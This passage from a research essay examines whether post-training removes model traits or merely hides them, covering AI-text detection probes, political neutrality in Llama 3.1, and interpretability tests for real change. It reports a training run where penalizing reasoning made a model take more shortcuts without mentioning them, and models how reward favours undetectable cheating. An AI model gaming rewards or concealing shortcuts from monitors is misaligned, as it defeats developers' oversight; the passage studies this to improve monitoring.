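| Base model | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Conversations only | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels added | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels added | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels added | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated task added | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Official fine-tuning | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

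The correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though other models had written the AI texts in the training examples. The stereotype helped on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal. Its effects on the other two collections were too uncertain to interpret.

Training on the correct labels also made the model worse than chance at telling whether a person or an AI wrote the chat messages. Probes still decoded their authorship about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 in the base model. Some properties that indicate AI writing in news articles indicate human writing in chats instead, and the model had learned to apply the rules for news to both. A developer who tested it only on articles and summaries would have concluded that the training had worked.

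Researchers could have forecast much of this failure from the base model. Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's representations of news texts and applied it to the 300 chat messages. Its readings correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well, so the fine-tuned models seem to have relied on features that the base model already represented. Laubrock knew about the inversion before running this test, so the test needs repeating on a judgment whose outcome nobody has seen.

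The experiment did not reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. Training on the conversations alone barely changed the model's performance, while the official fine-tuning made it worse on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries and better on the chats. The official training used about 940,000 conversations and changed all the weights, whereas Laubrock used about 2% as many and trained with LoRA. The experiment shows that labels can set the direction of a readout, but it does not identify which part of the official data caused the decline.

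### Neutral answers about politics

Political neutrality is a more familiar goal of post-training than recognizing AI text. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which was trained with instruction training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of response people prefer. Earlier work had used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model that separates Republican from Democratic text, with an AUROC of 0.935.

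Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and argued that abortion access should be a right. The Instruct model gave descriptions or listed arguments for both sides. Its readings along the partisan direction also varied less, from −0.011 to 0.388, compared with −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to look for more specific political features and found five, including one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. These were active on some of the prompts in the base model but on none in the Instruct model. Tam then steered both models with two of these features on 12 of the prompts. The base model's text on political subjects became more partisan. For example, with the anti-Biden feature added, it called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the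 Instruct model still described them neutrally.

Tam concludes that preference training disconnected the model's partisan structure from its output but left the structure intact. The results support a weaker claim, that the Instruct model can clearly still distinguish partisan texts, because Tam found the partisan direction in that model's own activations. But Tam did not look for a separate partisan direction in the base model, and acknowledges that the base model's readings along the Instruct direction may not measure partisanship. The representations of the prompts also changed a lot. On average, the two models shared only about 18 of the 64 features active on a prompt.

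Steering changed the partisan reading by exactly the same amount in the two models. The algebra of steering guarantees this in any model, so it is not evidence about either one, although Tam takes it as a sign that the representation still responds.

The connection also can't be completely cut, because in the earlier work, amplifying the full partisan direction reversed the Instruct model's political stance. At the highest strength Tam used, the full direction shifted the partisan reading by 12, while the two political features shifted it by less than 1.5. The features may have been too weak to overcome the model's neutral style. DPO similarly made OLMo 3 harder to steer towards evil, although directions from early in pretraining still had an effect.

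Here too, the same model could look neutral or biased depending on the format of the test a developer chose. Several studies have found that assistants lean left when they have to agree or disagree with political statements. Tam points out that such questions rule out a balanced answer, which the Instruct model gave when it could write freely.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

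During training, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to their number, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

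In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Nobody reported measuring the model's activations, so it is unclear whether the model still represented shortcuts as shortcuts when it didn't mention them.

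Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, notes that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet. Training pressure on the reasoning may not have caused the ability, but it could make a model harder to monitor.

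### Where bad behaviour could go

The researchers who hope to map about a thousand dimensions of a model's character say their plan might fail. Developers could find those dimensions, train the model until it has good values on all of them, and in doing so push the bad behaviour into another thousand dimensions that they do not measure. A large model has trillions of weights, so it has plenty of room for this.

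A simple calculation shows when to expect it. Let x be the amount of cheating that a monitor can detect and y the amount that it can't. If each unit of cheating earns a reward of r and each detected unit costs a penalty of β, the training score is

r(x + y) − βx.

With r = 1 and β = 3, removing a unit of detectable cheating improves the score by 2, and adding a unit of undetectable cheating improves it by 1. A larger penalty discourages detectable cheating more strongly but leaves the reward for undetectable cheating unchanged. The worry is therefore most serious in reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating increases the reward. It is weaker for fine-tuning on good examples, which doesn't reward hidden misbehaviour.

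Even without such a reward, behaviour can get worse in unmeasured ways because dimensions are coupled. Consistency training, for example, teaches a model to respond in the same way whether or not a prompt contains some irrelevant cue. A developer might use it to reduce sycophancy by training a model to ignore a user's hint about which answer they favour. Imran and colleagues (2026) found that training directly for this can make the model's written reasoning less faithful, meaning that it less accurately reflects what influenced the answer. One possible reason is that a model trained to write the same response with and without the hint also learns not to mention the hint, even when it still affects the answer.

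A model may also show a different character in its reasoning than in its answers, so training against bad behaviour in one could move it into the other. More fundamentally, some of the behaviour may not come from a character at all. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that the underlying network has goals of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. If so, a developer could get every dimension of the assistant's character right without changing those goals.

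### Three replies

The researchers' first response is to avoid putting training pressure on whatever a developer uses to see what the model is doing. Google's policy on written reasoning follows this principle. But the developer then can't use the most informative measurements to correct the model directly. Choosing between finished models based on a measurement also applies some pressure, though much less than training does. Training on a measurement can adjust every weight at every step, whereas picking the best of 20 models is a single choice among 20 options.

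They also suggest training on coarse statistics. A developer could require only that a hint not change how often the model gives each answer overall, rather than requiring the same response with and without the hint. The model could then still mention the hint in its reasoning. Imran and colleagues got better results with this kind of training. But a model can also meet a coarse target in undesirable ways. For example, it could get the right average by giving in to half of its users and contradicting the other half.

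The third idea is to give a model a good character during pretraining or midtraining and then rely on later training to develop it, without adding penalties at the end. This doesn't train the model against the measurements, so it is less likely to teach the model to hide anything. The evidence that the early character lasts is mixed. Comments added to the pretraining data had lasting effects on a model's values, but the documents about the dispatchers' charter had much less influence after reinforcement learning. If later training still rewards cheating, good early training may only delay it. It is also unknown whether the effects of early training remain predictable once models become more capable than people.

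### Telling hiding from real change

A model needs to represent cruelty to recognize a cruel request or write a convincing villain, so a direction for evil that persists through post-training may be harmless. The survival of a representation is not enough to show that a model is hiding bad behaviour. The risk depends on whether the representation still affects what the model does, and under what conditions.

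The most useful evidence comes from something the training did not target. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Improvement in both would have been good evidence of real change. For character traits, a developer can hold out some tests that use unfamiliar subjects and formats, since the readout that Laubrock trained on news worked on textbook summaries but failed on chats.

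Copying activations between versions of a model can help locate a change, as it did in OLMo 2. Suppose a model has stopped giving dangerous advice after training. If inserting its old activations for the user's request brings the advice back, training probably changed how the model represents such requests. If only the old activations after the request bring it back, the change is more likely to be in the readout. Mixing activations from two versions sometimes produces behaviour that neither version shows, so a developer should also test the same swap on a task that training didn't affect.

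Another test is how easily the behaviour returns. A developer could fine-tune two similar models, one that has had a trait trained away and one that never had it, on the same small set of bad examples. If the first model shows the trait much sooner, the earlier training probably suppressed the trait and left most of it in place. The comparison model is essential because emergent misalignment can appear even in a model that behaved well to begin with.

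These tests cover only dimensions that someone has thought of. Comparing a model's activations on random text before and after training can reveal some unexpected changes, because the developer does not need to choose a trait in advance. This worked well on narrowly fine-tuned models but may work poorly on models given the more varied training that ordinary assistants receive.
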